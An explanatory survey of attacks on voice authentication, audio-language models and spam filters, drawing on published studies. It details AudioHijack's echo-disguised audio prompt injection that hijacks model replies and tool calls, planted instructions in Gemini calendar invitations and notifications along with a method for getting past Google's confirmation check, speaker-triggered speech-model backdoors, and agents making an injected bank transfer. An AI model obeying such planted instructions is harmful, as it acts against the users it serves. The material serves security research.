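1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Against the strongest detector combined with Amazon's call-centre product, Connect Voice ID, a single attempt had about a 3 percent chance of success. This gives a 9 percent chance of at least one success in three attempts and a 16 percent chance in six. Across all the combinations, the six-attempt figure ranged from about 10 percent to 99 percent.

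These calculated figures are probably too high because they assume that attempts are independent. If a system rejects a clone because the victim's voice is hard to imitate, it will probably reject the next one too. In the WeChat results, an average of 1.33 of the six clones per person worked, or 22 percent. If the attempts had been independent, attackers would have got into 78 percent of accounts, but they got into 64 percent. Even so, a bank could hardly accept a 10 percent chance of failure against a determined fraudster.

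Connect Voice ID had no detector of its own at the time, and accepted 65 percent of the altered clones. Amazon added a detector after Kassis and Hengartner reported their findings, but the two researchers did not test it. The alterations also made the clones less convincing to people. Twenty listeners compared clones with genuine recordings of the same people, and judged the speakers to be different for 30 percent of the unaltered clones and 50 percent of the altered ones. If a bank later has someone listen to a disputed call, that person may therefore be more likely to notice an altered clone than an unaltered one.

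### What detectors can and can't recognise

ASVspoof is a series of public challenges in which research teams test spoofing detectors on the same data. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth edition, which was much harder than earlier ones. The genuine speech came from volunteers who recorded themselves on many kinds of equipment, whereas earlier editions used studio recordings. The fakes came from 16 attacks that did not appear in the training data. Contributors tuned their cloning systems against stand-in detectors, and the organisers compressed much of the audio as a phone network or website would.

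AASIST, a detector design, had an equal error rate of 0.83 percent on the 2019 data and 29 percent on the new data. The best team that used only the supplied training data reached 8.6 percent. Teams in the open condition could add outside data and large pretrained speech models, and the best of those teams reached 2.6 percent.

An equal error rate assumes that someone has chosen the ideal threshold, which requires knowing the right answers. A bank has to set its threshold beforehand. The organisers therefore also calculated a cost,

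cost = 1.9 × (share of genuine speech rejected) + (share of fake speech accepted).

The organizers assumed that 5 percent of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as harmful as rejecting a genuine speaker. The weight of 1.9 is then (1/10) × (0.95/0.05). The best open system had a weighted error of 0.075 at its ideal threshold. At the threshold based on these assumptions, its weighted error was 1, because it accepted every fake. The system ranked recordings well, but its scores ran from 0 to 1 and did not represent the odds needed for that threshold. The rules did not require teams to correct this. The correction is fairly easy, but skipping it can make an excellent detector useless.

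Detectors have since improved a great deal on ASVspoof 5. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper on a commercial detector, reports an equal error rate of 0.14 percent for that detector and lists four competitors between 0.38 and 0.79 percent. But the attacks in the test date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have had two years to study them. A bank also needs to know how well a detector works on speech from newly released generators.

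Whether a cloned voice can pass seems to depend a lot on the system that generated it. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 0.03 percent for its detector on one dataset and 3.6 percent on ASVspoof 5. Within ASVspoof 5, the rate was 0.5 percent for clones made with the XTTS system and 7.7 percent for those made with YourTTS. Compression mattered less, with rates from 2.9 percent to 4.5 percent in the most compressed condition.

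Compression and noise hurt detectors of cloned speech far more in a Russian-language test. In *Evaluating Generalization and Robustness in Russian Anti-Spoofing* (2026), the best detector for each type of compression had an equal error rate between 13 and 24 percent. With added noise, the best rate was 29 percent. Arena-1B, the best detector on a common mobile-phone format, had a rate of 45 percent in noise, close to the 50 percent that guessing would give. A detector with a near-perfect score on English audiobooks therefore works poorly for a customer who calls from a busy street and speaks a language the developers neglected.

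ASVspoof 5 also leaves out the attack that matters most for a smart speaker, a clone played aloud in a room. In its two scenarios, the attacker posts the clone online or feeds it straight into a phone line. *ASVspoof 2021* (2021) included recordings replayed through loudspeakers, and the organisers found them difficult to detect in real, variable rooms. Two years later, Kassis and Hengartner still considered replay an unsolved problem.

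A newer dataset, described in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), contains speech perturbed so that a verifier would accept it as another person's. The perturbations that Dar and colleagues studied targeted a transcript and shifted the speaker's vector only as a side effect. Wang and colleagues' dataset contains 628,000 altered samples, or 800 hours of audio, made with four attack methods against eight verifiers. For the over-the-air part, the researchers used three playback devices and three recording devices.

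Playback weakens such perturbations, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate this effect and used the network to optimise the perturbations. This raised the success rate by an average of 17.8 percentage points, and at least 33.5 percent of the attacks worked after playback. The researchers' own detector had an equal error rate of 11.2 percent, lower than the other detectors they tried. At the threshold that gives this rate, it would refuse the genuine owner about one time in nine, too often for everyday use.

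### Voice as one signal among several

Banks adopted voice identification because it is more convenient than a password and seemed more secure. Wenger and colleagues listed JP Morgan Chase and HSBC as users in 2021, and Kassis and Hengartner listed Citibank and First Direct in 2023, though policies may have changed since. Kassis and Hengartner quote a TD Bank advertising slogan, "No one else has a voice just like you", but a human mimic had already got past HSBC's check without any software. Makers of home assistants have promised less. According to Kassis and Hengartner, neither Siri nor Google Assistant enforced strong security or used a spoofing detector.

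A voice also makes a poor password because people give away samples of it in videos and calls, and they can't change it once it has been cloned. In *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025) conclude that threats have grown along with the adoption of voice authentication. They list poisoned training data and altered recordings as threats alongside cloned voices.

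Checking the voice can still be worthwhile. The standard verifier in ASVspoof 5 had an equal error rate of 5 percent against other people's natural voices, so it would stop most visitors, children and television presenters. The owner doesn't have to do anything extra, while an attacker must pick a victim and find clean recordings. In the University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?*, Kassis says voice authentication is obviously better than no additional security but calls the existing detectors critically flawed.

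The benefit depends on what a voice match allows. Suppose a clone passes the voice check 16 percent of the time and an attacker has a 1 percent chance of also controlling the victim's phone. If a transfer requires both, and the two are independent, the attacker succeeds 0.16 percent of the time. If the bank skips the phone approval whenever the voice matches, the attacker succeeds at least 16 percent of the time. The 1 percent figure is invented, and a fraudster who talks the customer into approving the transfer would defeat the phone check too.

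Fakes are rare among ordinary calls, so most of a detector's alarms can be false. If one call in 10,000 is fake and the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine callers, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every fake it could catch. A bank could reasonably ask flagged callers for another proof of identity instead of refusing them, since most would be genuine customers.

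## What changes when the assistant is a language model that listens and acts?

An attacker who clones a voice has to pass as the device's owner. With an audio-language model, the owner may unknowingly deliver the attack, for example by asking the assistant to summarise a recording that the attacker has altered. The attacker can also aim for more than a false transcript, because many of these models can search the web, read a calendar or send email.

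### Why a recording can act as an instruction

An audio-language model works on one sequence of vectors. Some come from the developer's written instructions, some from the user's typed or spoken request, and some from the recording the user wants it to analyse. The model predicts its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using everything earlier in the sequence.

Developers train many of these models to obey spoken requests, so the models can't treat all sound as content to process and take instructions only from text. In a voice chat, a single recording may contain both the request and the content it refers to, and nothing in the input sequence reliably separates the two.

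If an attacker spoke an instruction over a recording, the user would hear it, and some audio-language models do not follow spoken instructions at all. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents AudioHijack, a method that alters a recording so that the model starts its reply with words the attacker chose, such as an agreement to download a file. The model predicts each token partly from those it has already produced, so it tends to continue as if the user had asked for the download.

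Bagdasaryan and colleagues had used the same idea in 2023. According to Chen and colleagues, Bagdasaryan's team showed that altered sounds could make a model output an instruction that would influence the rest of the conversation. The team tested only two models, as a proof of concept, and did not limit how audible the alterations were.

### The user as attacker and the user as victim

Most earlier attacks on audio-language models were jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get answers the developer has forbidden. The first were written jailbreak prompts read aloud, and later ones edited the speech or added perturbations to it. In a jailbreak, the user controls the whole input and doesn't need to hide the attack from anyone.

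In AudioHijack, the user is the victim. The attacker is a third party who can alter the recording but can't see or change what the user asks, and the user may hear the altered recording. These constraints make the attack much harder than a jailbreak. The attack also avoids much of a model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful questions. Sending an email is an acceptable action for an assistant, and is harmful here only because the user didn't ask for it.

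Chen and colleagues assume a white-box attacker and describe several ways the recording could reach the model. A user might upload a podcast or video, or someone in an online meeting might play altered sound to an AI note-taker. Some agents also fetch media from web pages and messages automatically, so the user may never hear the recording.

### Tokens, unknown requests and audible noise

AudioHijack searches for an altered recording x′ that solves

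minimise E[L(M(x′, c), r)] + α·D(x′) + β·A(x′).

Here c is a user's request, M is the model and r is the answer the attacker wants. The loss L is low when the model is likely to give that answer, and E is the average over many requests. D penalises audible changes, A penalises the attack when the model's attention to the recording is too low, and α and β set the weights of these penalties. The attacker follows the gradient, as in attacks on speech recognisers, but faces three obstacles.

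The audio tokenizer in some models blocks the gradient. It compares each short piece of sound with a fixed list of vectors, the codebook, and keeps only the number of the nearest one. A tiny change to the sound usually leaves that number the same, so the gradient is zero, as it is with rounding. The shortcut that worked for rounding fails here because the language model looks up a new vector for each token, and this vector has a different number of dimensions from the one the tokenizer started with.

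Chen and colleagues instead gave every codebook entry a weight that depends on its distance from the sound. If the weights are proportional to e^(−distance), two entries at distances 1 and 2 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If a small change to the sound moves the distances to 1.1 and 1.9, the nearest entry is still the same, but the weights become 0.69 and 0.31. The attacker can now see that the change moves the sound towards the second entry. The real method also adds random noise to the weights. It uses the weights only to calculate the gradient, and the model still runs on the nearest entries.

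The attacker also doesn't know what the user will ask. AudioHijack handles this by averaging over 100 sample requests, much as Qin and colleagues averaged over simulated rooms. This helped, but the researchers noticed that failed attacks had something else in common. A language model assigns attention weights, which determine how much each earlier part of the sequence contributes to the next token. When an attack failed on a new request, the request had drawn attention away from the recording. The researchers therefore added the penalty

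A = max(κ − W, 0),

where W is the average attention on the recording and κ is the minimum the attacker wants.

They measured the effect on Voxtral-Mini, a small open model from the French company Mistral AI. Recordings optimised for a single request produced the intended behaviour in 18 to 65 percent of tests with new requests, depending on the behaviour. Recordings optimised for many requests succeeded more than 77 percent of the time, and adding the attention penalty raised their success rate by 1 to 14 percentage points.

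A perturbation strong enough to control a whole answer is usually audible as noise, so Chen and colleagues disguised it as echo. Echoes in a room mix each moment of a sound with faint, delayed copies of the sound just before it. The researchers started from a room's impulse response, then adjusted this mixture separately for each short stretch of the recording. The penalty D measures how much the result differs from the same recording with ordinary echo.

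The altered recordings had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 29 to 30 decibels, compared with 22 to 27 for the better of two methods that added noise. But the first figure excludes the added echo, because the researchers compared each altered recording with a version of the original that already had echo. They ran no listening test. "Disguised" describes the sounds more accurately than "inaudible," the word used in press reports such as Futurism's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos*. Someone who knows a song well might notice the extra echo, though few people would take it for an attack.

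### Thirteen models under attack

Chen and colleagues attacked 13 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They tried to make each model say that it heard nothing, refuse a request, state something false, pass on a phishing link or adopt a strange persona. They tested every altered recording with 100 requests that they had not used to build it, for 13,000 attempts in all, and used three language models to judge whether each answer showed the intended behaviour. The average success rate ranged from 84 to 94 percent across the behaviours. VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni resisted false statements slightly better than the others because they sometimes corrected the statements later in the conversation.

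SpeechGPT was the exception. Attacks on it succeeded only 15 to 42 percent of the time. The researchers attribute this to its vocabulary of just 1,000 audio tokens. GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio, which also use tokens, have more than 16,300. With a small vocabulary, many slightly different sounds become the same token, which leaves the attacker fewer ways to steer the model. This explanation is plausible, but SpeechGPT also differs from the others in age and design, and nobody tested the effect of vocabulary size alone. A small vocabulary would probably also discard detail that ordinary users need.

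For the three models that could use software tools, an attack counted as successful only if the model called the right tool with the right details. The ranges in the table cover two ways of wording the attacker's target answer.

| Action | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | 99–100% | 91–92% | 91–96% |
| Download a file | 86–100% | 78–83% | 89–95% |
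| Read the calendar and email it to the attacker | 95% | 83% | 59% |

The attacks' average success rate across the three models ranged from 79 percent for the calendar theft to 96 percent for one version of the web search. These headline figures from the abstract cover tool use on three models, not every behaviour on all 13. Voxtral-Mini resisted the calendar theft best because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

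The attack works less well when the altered part is a small share of the recording. In a test on Gemma-3n, Google's small model for phones, 15 altered seconds made the model reply that it couldn't hear in 97 percent of attempts with a one-minute clip, but in only 58 percent with a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds of the longer clip raised the rate to 89 percent. The computation took half an hour to two hours, and the attacker could then reuse the recording against anyone who used that model.

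### From open models to paid services

Chen and colleagues then sent recordings to three models that Microsoft and Mistral offer as online services. For each behaviour, they chose 50 recordings that had already worked on a downloaded model. They used Phi-4-Multimodal to make the recordings for Microsoft's service and Voxtral-Mini to make those for both Mistral services.

| Intended behaviour | Microsoft, Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral, Voxtral-Mini | Mistral, Voxtral-Small |
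|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| State something false | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Pass on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopt a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

In the first two columns, the service ran essentially the same model that the attacker had downloaded. Voxtral-Small is a better test of transfer because it has the same audio encoder as Voxtral-Mini but a different and much larger language model. The success rate fell for every behaviour, and the average dropped from 72 percent to 45 percent. It fell most for the phishing link, probably because the model had to reproduce an exact web address.

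An attacker therefore needs the weights of the target model or a closely related one. The researchers acknowledge that their recordings don't transfer well between model families, so AudioHijack may not work on an assistant whose developer has never released a similar model. As with Whisper, products built on open models are the most exposed.

Microsoft told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that the study tested direct interactions with the model under controlled conditions. It said that in practice developers build models into applications, and that it offers them tools and guidance for adding more protection. Microsoft is right that the study did not attack a finished product. The researchers chose the tools themselves and list integrated platforms and devices as future work. But Microsoft leaves the extra protection to each developer, so its reply does not show that any particular application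 is safe. Mistral did not respond, according to Futurism.

The researchers also sent every recording as a file and reported no test with a loudspeaker and a microphone. Futurism's article opens with a background video hijacking a nearby smart speaker, which goes beyond this evidence. Attacks on speech recognisers have often failed when played in a room, and AudioHijack may be especially fragile because it hides its signal in a pattern of echoes and a room would add echoes of its own. The experiments do support a warning about recordings that a user uploads or an agent downloads.

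### Warnings, self-review and attention

No defence existed for this attack, so Chen and colleagues adapted several from text and speech recognition.

Warning the model did little to stop the attack. The researchers added a prompt that described the attack, gave examples and told the model to ignore planted instructions. For most behaviours, the attack's success rate fell by less than 7 percentage points, though it fell further for refusals and phishing links. The researchers had not designed the recordings to overcome this prompt, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

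They also had the model check whether its own answer matched the user's request. This caught 28 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged 4 percent of ordinary answers. The check almost never caught attacks that made the model refuse a request or claim to hear nothing, since both are normal assistant responses. It was better at detecting openly malicious behaviour.

Another detector hid some of the audio tokens and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Its equal error rate was between 21 and 36 percent, far too high for everyday use. A version of WaveGuard, which looks for answers that change when software processes the recording, did barely better than guessing, probably because filtering and similar processing leave the echo pattern mostly intact. The researchers also had to replace WaveGuard's comparison of transcripts with a comparison of the model's internal scores, because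 an audio-language model can word the same answer in many ways. That change may have weakened the defence.

The best detector was a simple classifier trained on how the model divided its attention between the recording and the user's request, since AudioHijack works by drawing attention to the recording. It caught 93 percent of attacks (recall), and 98 percent of the recordings it flagged were attacks (precision).

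The researchers then lowered the minimum κ in the attention penalty, so that the attack drew less attention to the recording. The detector's recall fell to 0.69 and its precision to 0.90, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. If half of the test recordings were attacks, these figures mean that the detector's false positive rate rose from about 2 to 8 percent. An attacker who knows about the detector can thus get nearly a third of attacks past it without making them much less effective.

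Even this adaptive attack was mild, because the researchers changed one setting and did not optimise the recording against the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues broke many defences that had passed tests of this kind. The detector also needs the model's attention weights, which a developer who rents the model as an online service may not be able to see.

### Instructions in an invitation or a notification

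An attacker may not need sound. Assistants built on Google's Gemini models read calendars, emails and messages for their users, and anyone can send an invitation or a message. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) planted instructions in the titles of calendar invitations, the subject lines of emails and the names of shared files. They wrote the instructions in ordinary language, without optimising them or having access to the model.

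In Gemini, a central language model called the orchestrator plans the task and calls on other agents, such as one for the calendar and one for the home. Google had designed the system so that only the orchestrator could start another agent, which should have stopped a calendar entry from controlling a window. But the calendar agent returns its output to the orchestrator. If the user asks about the week's events, that output includes the title of the attacker's invitation, and the orchestrator may follow the instructions in that title.

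The planted text could tell Gemini to wait until the user said something ordinary, such as "thanks", which made the action look like a response to the user. In this way the researchers opened windows, switched on a boiler and deleted calendar events. They could also start a video call that showed the user. They demonstrated 14 attacks, all on their own accounts, and rated 73 percent of the threats they analysed as high to critical. That percentage depends on their own scoring system, which assumes that most attacks are very likely to work. Users can limit the attacks by stopping Google Calendar from automatically adding invitations from strangers.

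Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google responded by adding more confirmation requests before sensitive actions, handling web links more strictly and using classifiers to detect planted instructions. It said these protections had reached all users before the researchers published. Google also said it had trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of such attacks to make the model itself more resistant.

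Yair, of the security company SafeBreach, then tested the new protections. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) describes how Yair planted instructions in messages from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. Gemini can read notifications aloud on Android, so anyone able to trigger a notification could give it instructions. The simplest attack made Gemini invent a message from one of the user's real contacts. A driver who hears the assistant read out a fake request from a manager has little reason to doubt it.

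The original attack, which waited for the user to say thanks, now failed every time, so Google's fix had worked against it. Yair inferred from the pattern of refusals that a check compared the user's "yes" with Gemini's previous output to see whether the user had agreed to the action. Yair got past this check by making that output include a request for permission that the user would not hear or understand. The user answered a harmless question, while the check found a matching request and allowed the action. This attack suits voice assistants especially well because Gemini turns on the microphone after asking a question and the user may not be looking at the screen.

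With this method, Yair could again open windows and start video calls. Two attacks that had failed in 2025 also worked: Gemini saved a false fact to its long-term memory, which follows the user's account to other devices, and set up a task to read the user's recent messages every day. SafeBreach reported the flaws in August 2025, and Google confirmed in November that improved classifiers stopped the attacks. According to The Hacker News (2026), there is no evidence that anyone used the technique outside the tests. The fix is on Google's servers, it adds, and users can also stop Gemini from reading notifications.

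The Hacker News (2026) reported that researchers at Miggo Security hid instructions in the description of a calendar invitation, which led Gemini to expose private meeting data and create deceptive events. The attack worked despite the changes Google had made after the 2025 research, and Google then added further protections, according to Android Authority. Google has written that this kind of injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

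These repairs mostly detect planted instructions or suspicious answers, and an attacker can look for wording that they miss. Asking the user to confirm an action is a stronger protection, but only if the user knows what they are agreeing to. Ordinary software could use a fixed template to write a question that names the action, then read it aloud in the user's language. Instructions planted in a message could still lead Gemini to request an action, but they could not change what the user hears before it happens.

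### A speech model that reacts to one voice

Unlike the attacks described so far, which alter the model's input, a backdoor attack alters the model itself. It is a form of poisoning in which the attacker adds a hidden rule during training, so that the model produces a chosen output whenever a certain trigger appears in the input. The model otherwise behaves normally.

A backdoor's trigger can be an everyday sound. *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (Xin, Lyu and Ma, 2026) found that poisoning 5 percent of the training samples was enough for the trigger to work nearly every time. The attacker must play the sound near the device or wait for it to occur.

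Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, used the victim's own voice as the trigger for a backdoor. The attacker, who could be a dishonest supplier or employee, needs recordings of the victim and a chance to fine-tune the model (train it further) before the victim uses it. The backdoor then activates when the victim speaks, without further action by the attacker. Speaker verification does not help, because the speaker is the owner.

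A recogniser should write down the same words whoever says them, but its internal features still contain a lot of information about the speaker. In Whisper, a simple classifier could use them to tell the target from other people about 98 percent of the time. The attack makes this information easier for the model to use, in two phases:

1. The attacker trains the model to transcribe speech and identify the speaker at the same time. For Whisper, this means minimising L_transcript + 0.3·L_speaker, where each L is the loss on one of the tasks.
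2. The attacker trains it on the target's speech with false transcripts, mixed with other people's speech and correct transcripts.

The researchers used two minutes of real speech from the actor Judi Dench and 18 minutes of cloned speech. In the simplest test, the model had to replace whatever she said with a fixed phrase. They tested it on real recordings from other sessions.

| Model | Activated by the target | Activated by other speakers | Activated in the FLEURS speech benchmark |
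|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90% | 2% | 0% |
| Parakeet (NVIDIA) | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77% | 4% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92% | 4% | 19% |

The two Qwen audio-language models produced the phrase so often for the wrong people that a user would soon notice. Whisper was much more selective, but its word error rate on FLEURS rose from 7 to 13 percent, which could make a careful buyer suspicious. The backdoor was hardest to notice in Parakeet, whose error rate rose by less than 2 percentage points on each of the three benchmarks.

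Judi Dench was also an unusually good target. With four other actors, the backdoor in Whisper activated for 50 to 68 percent of recordings. Results varied widely between training runs. Limiting Dench's recordings to phone-line frequencies reduced her average activation rate from 90 to 53 percent.

A second backdoor changed the meaning of what she said by adding or removing a "not". It succeeded in only 35 percent of the recordings where such a change was possible. Leaving out the first phase lowered this to 13 percent, even with the same total amount of training. The first phase mattered much less for the fixed phrase, probably because the model can learn one constant output from almost any trace of the speaker's voice.

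In one test, Krčo and colleagues trained Whisper to add a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the target's transcript. Whisper added it for 93 percent of her recordings according to the detailed results, or 97 percent according to the abstract. The researchers then gave the altered transcripts to four language-model agents that controlled a simulated bank. Claude Haiku made the transfer in 48 percent of cases, GPT-4o in 57 percent, Claude Sonnet in 71 percent and Claude Opus in 82 percent. Multiplying these rates by 93 percent gives an overall success rate for the attack of roughly 45 to 77 percent, depending on the agent.

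GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer agents may be more cautious. But this attack is harder for an agent to recognise than a planted calendar entry, because the request arrives as part of the user's own message. As Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* (2026) points out, the agent has every reason to think the person at the microphone asked for the money. Someone who read the transcript would see the extra sentence, but many voice products never show a transcript.

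Disguising every speaker's voice before transcription made the backdoor activate less often, but an adaptive attacker got around this. Training the tampered Whisper model further on clean recordings worked better. It almost eliminated the backdoor and didn't require any recordings of the target. According to Help Net Security, the greatest risk is therefore to people who run someone else's modified speech model as they received it.

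## How does a word-counting spam filter work, and how was it beaten?

Many early spam filters used naive Bayes, a method that counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate email, then combines the counts into the probability that a message is spam. Spammers choose the words in their emails, so they tried to lower that probability by adding words common in legitimate email.

### From word counts to a probability

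*A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) proposed replacing rules that users wrote by hand and had to keep updating with a naive Bayes filter. The filter learns from email that people have already sorted. It calculates a likelihood ratio for each word by dividing the share of spam that contains the word by the share of legitimate email that contains it. A word that appears in 10 percent of spam and 0.5 percent of legitimate email has a ratio of 20.

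The filter starts from the prior odds, which are the number of spam messages for every legitimate one in the mail as a whole. It then multiplies by the ratio r of each word in the new message:

odds of spam = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ.

Odds of o correspond to a probability of o/(1 + o). The numbers in this example are invented:

| Words in the message | Calculation | Odds of spam | Probability of spam |
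|---|---|---|---|
| None counted yet | even prior odds | 1 | 50% |
| Two spam words, ratios 20 and 6 | 1 × 20 × 6 | 120 | 99.2% |
| Three ordinary words as well, ratios 0.2, 0.25 and 1/3 | 120 × 1/60 | 2 | 67% |
| Two more ordinary words, ratio 0.2 each | 2 × 0.04 | 0.08 | 7% |

If the filter blocks everything above 90 percent, adding three ordinary words is enough to get the message delivered, even though it still contains the two spam words and the offer.

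Multiplying the ratios is correct only if words occur independently within each kind of mail. But spam that contains "mortgage" is more likely than other spam to contain "lenders", so multiplying makes the filter overconfident. *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) gives the spam probabilities of "refinance", "lenders" and "mortgage" in one filter as 0.9612, 0.9862 and 0.9995. Multiplying the corresponding odds gives about 3.5 million to one, although the three words tend to appear together and are closer to one piece of evidence than three. Sahami and colleagues did not consider their filter's probabilities very accurate, and the filter treated a message as junk only if its spam probability was above 99.9 percent. Another filter, POPFile, even counted each repetition of a word as new evidence, and *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Virus Bulletin, 2006) showed how to exploit this.

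The method became popular after *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) described a version that was easy to copy. Graham told Haskins in an interview that earlier Bayesian filters had not worked very well. Graham's filter used only the fifteen words whose spam probabilities were furthest from neutral, and counted each word's appearances in legitimate email twice to reduce false positives. It missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones.

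Those figures come from a filter trained and tested on Graham's own mail. Graham argued that every user should have a personal filter, because spammers cannot easily guess the words that mark one person's legitimate email. For Graham, a programmer, "Lisp" worked almost like a password. But one spam message got through because it happened to contain "Perl", "Python" and a friend's surname.

### Adding innocent words

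A spammer can get past such a filter by using fewer incriminating words or more innocent ones. Graham found in 2003 that disguising the incriminating words backfired. "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848 in Graham's filter and "V1agra" 0.9998, because hardly anyone writes "V1agra" in a legitimate email. Rewriting the whole message in neutral language was more likely to work, but spammers' software couldn't do it, and Graham wrote that it would take AI.

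Adding innocent words, which researchers call the good-word attack, is much easier to automate. But some words help far more than others. To bring odds of 120 below 1, a spammer needs three words with a ratio of 0.2, but 46 words with a ratio of 0.9. The attack therefore depends on how well the spammer can guess which words the filter treats as strongly innocent.

*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes a 2004 experiment in which only 0.04 percent of spam messages padded with random words got past the POPFile filter. Graham-Cumming then sent one user 10,000 versions of a message, each containing a web bug, a remote image that notifies the sender when someone opens the email. A second filter, trained on the versions that got through, identified a small set of words that worked. They included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", according to the mailing-list discussion *spam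 classification breaker*, where one contributor suggested that Graham-Cumming might once have stayed at a Marriott in Berkshire. Such words would be useless against most other people's filters, and users can disable the web bug by blocking remote images.

Common English words are a better guess. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu added words to a very short spam message, making 1,000 copies for each number of words added. They tested the copies on SpamBayes, an open-source filter that labels mail as spam, legitimate or "unsure".

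| Words added | Random dictionary words: unsure | Random dictionary words: legitimate | Common words: unsure | Common words: legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 516 | 0 | 984 | 0 |
| 100 | 978 | 0 | 57 | 943 |
| 200 | 731 | 269 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 142 | 858 | 0 | 1,000 |

CRM114, a filter that also looks at multi-word patterns, caught every copy. Critics objected that the test messages had very little header information, which most such filters rely on heavily. Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, repeated the SpamBayes test, and 781 of 1,000 copies passed with 100 common words added. However, Meyer's original message was easy to disguise because it scored only 0.93, just above SpamBayes's spam threshold of 0.9.

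The best evidence on how many words a spammer needs to add comes from Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which also gives each word a weight but chooses all the weights together to best separate spam from legitimate email. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

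| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: test emails | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: test emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares public texts with spam | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Uses the first good words found by testing | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Searches for the best words by testing | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

To test words, the spammer first needs a message that the filter only just blocks. To make one, the spammer changes a legitimate email into a spam message one word at a time until the filter blocks it. If adding a word then gets this message through, it must be a good word.

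Without an attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31 percent less spam than naive Bayes. But it gave some words very large weights, so a spammer who could find those words needed fewer of them to get a message through. Adding random dictionary words made spam easier for both filters to catch, probably because so many spammers were already doing it. Both filters wrongly blocked 10 percent of legitimate email in this test, partly because users had labelled some messages incorrectly. The filters were more vulnerable when Lowd and Meek set that rate at 5 percent.

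With the best words added, naive Bayes blocked 87 percent less spam and maximum entropy blocked over 99 percent less. Lowd and Meek then retrained the filters with 5,000 extra messages, in which they had disguised the spam in the same way, and both filters again blocked about as much spam as before the attack. Wittel and Wu had found retraining much less useful, since 735 of 1,000 copies still passed when they added 100 common words. But they had retrained SpamBayes on the original spam message, without the added words, so the filter could not learn that spammers were using them.

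Lowd and Meek's spammer did not look for new words after the filters changed. Their result shows that a filter can recover from one attack, and they say explicitly that they assume providers can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

### How many test emails reveal the weak points?

A provider might keep a filter's word weights secret to protect it. Lowd and Meek (2005) asked in *Adversarial Learning* how many test emails a spammer would need to get around this secrecy. They analyzed linear filters, which add up a weight for each word and compare the total with a threshold. Naive Bayes is a linear filter because taking the logarithm of the odds turns its multiplication into addition.

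The spammer has an ideal message and wants to change as few words as possible. For some linear filters, even finding out whether a particular word can ever affect the result is an intractable problem. But the spammer doesn't need to know every weight. A simple search is enough:

1. Start with any message that gets through, and list how it differs from the ideal spam.
2. Undo a change if the message still gets through without it.
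3. Replace two changes with one other change if the message still gets through.
4. Stop when neither step is possible.

The resulting message never has more than twice the minimum number of changes. If a message with fewer than half as many changes could get through, at least one of its changes would need to have a larger effect than two of the current ones combined, and step 3 would have found that change. The number of test emails grows only polynomially with the number of words the filter uses, so the search remains feasible for larger vocabularies.

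In practice the search did better than the guarantee, and no result had more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes. Against naive Bayes, the median result was 23 changed words after 261,000 test emails, using a dictionary of 23,000 words. With only 1,000 common words to try, it was 34 changed words after 25,000 test emails. But the search failed at the start in 16 percent of the naive Bayes runs and 28 percent of the maximum entropy runs, because changing words in the body was not enough to change the filter's decision.

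Whether 25,000 test emails is a lot depends on how many people share the filter. Lowd and Meek suggest that sending 100,000 would be reasonable to get 10 million messages through, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects 1,000 accounts. This supports Graham's case for personal filters, although a large provider can collect far more training data with a shared one.

### Spam filtering as a game

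Retraining responds to an attack after it has happened. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues tried to anticipate the attack by treating the spammer and the filter as two players in a game. In their main example, the spammer gains 20 points when a spam message gets through and loses 1 point for each added word. The filter gains 1 point for each correct decision, loses 1 for each spam message it misses, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message it blocks.

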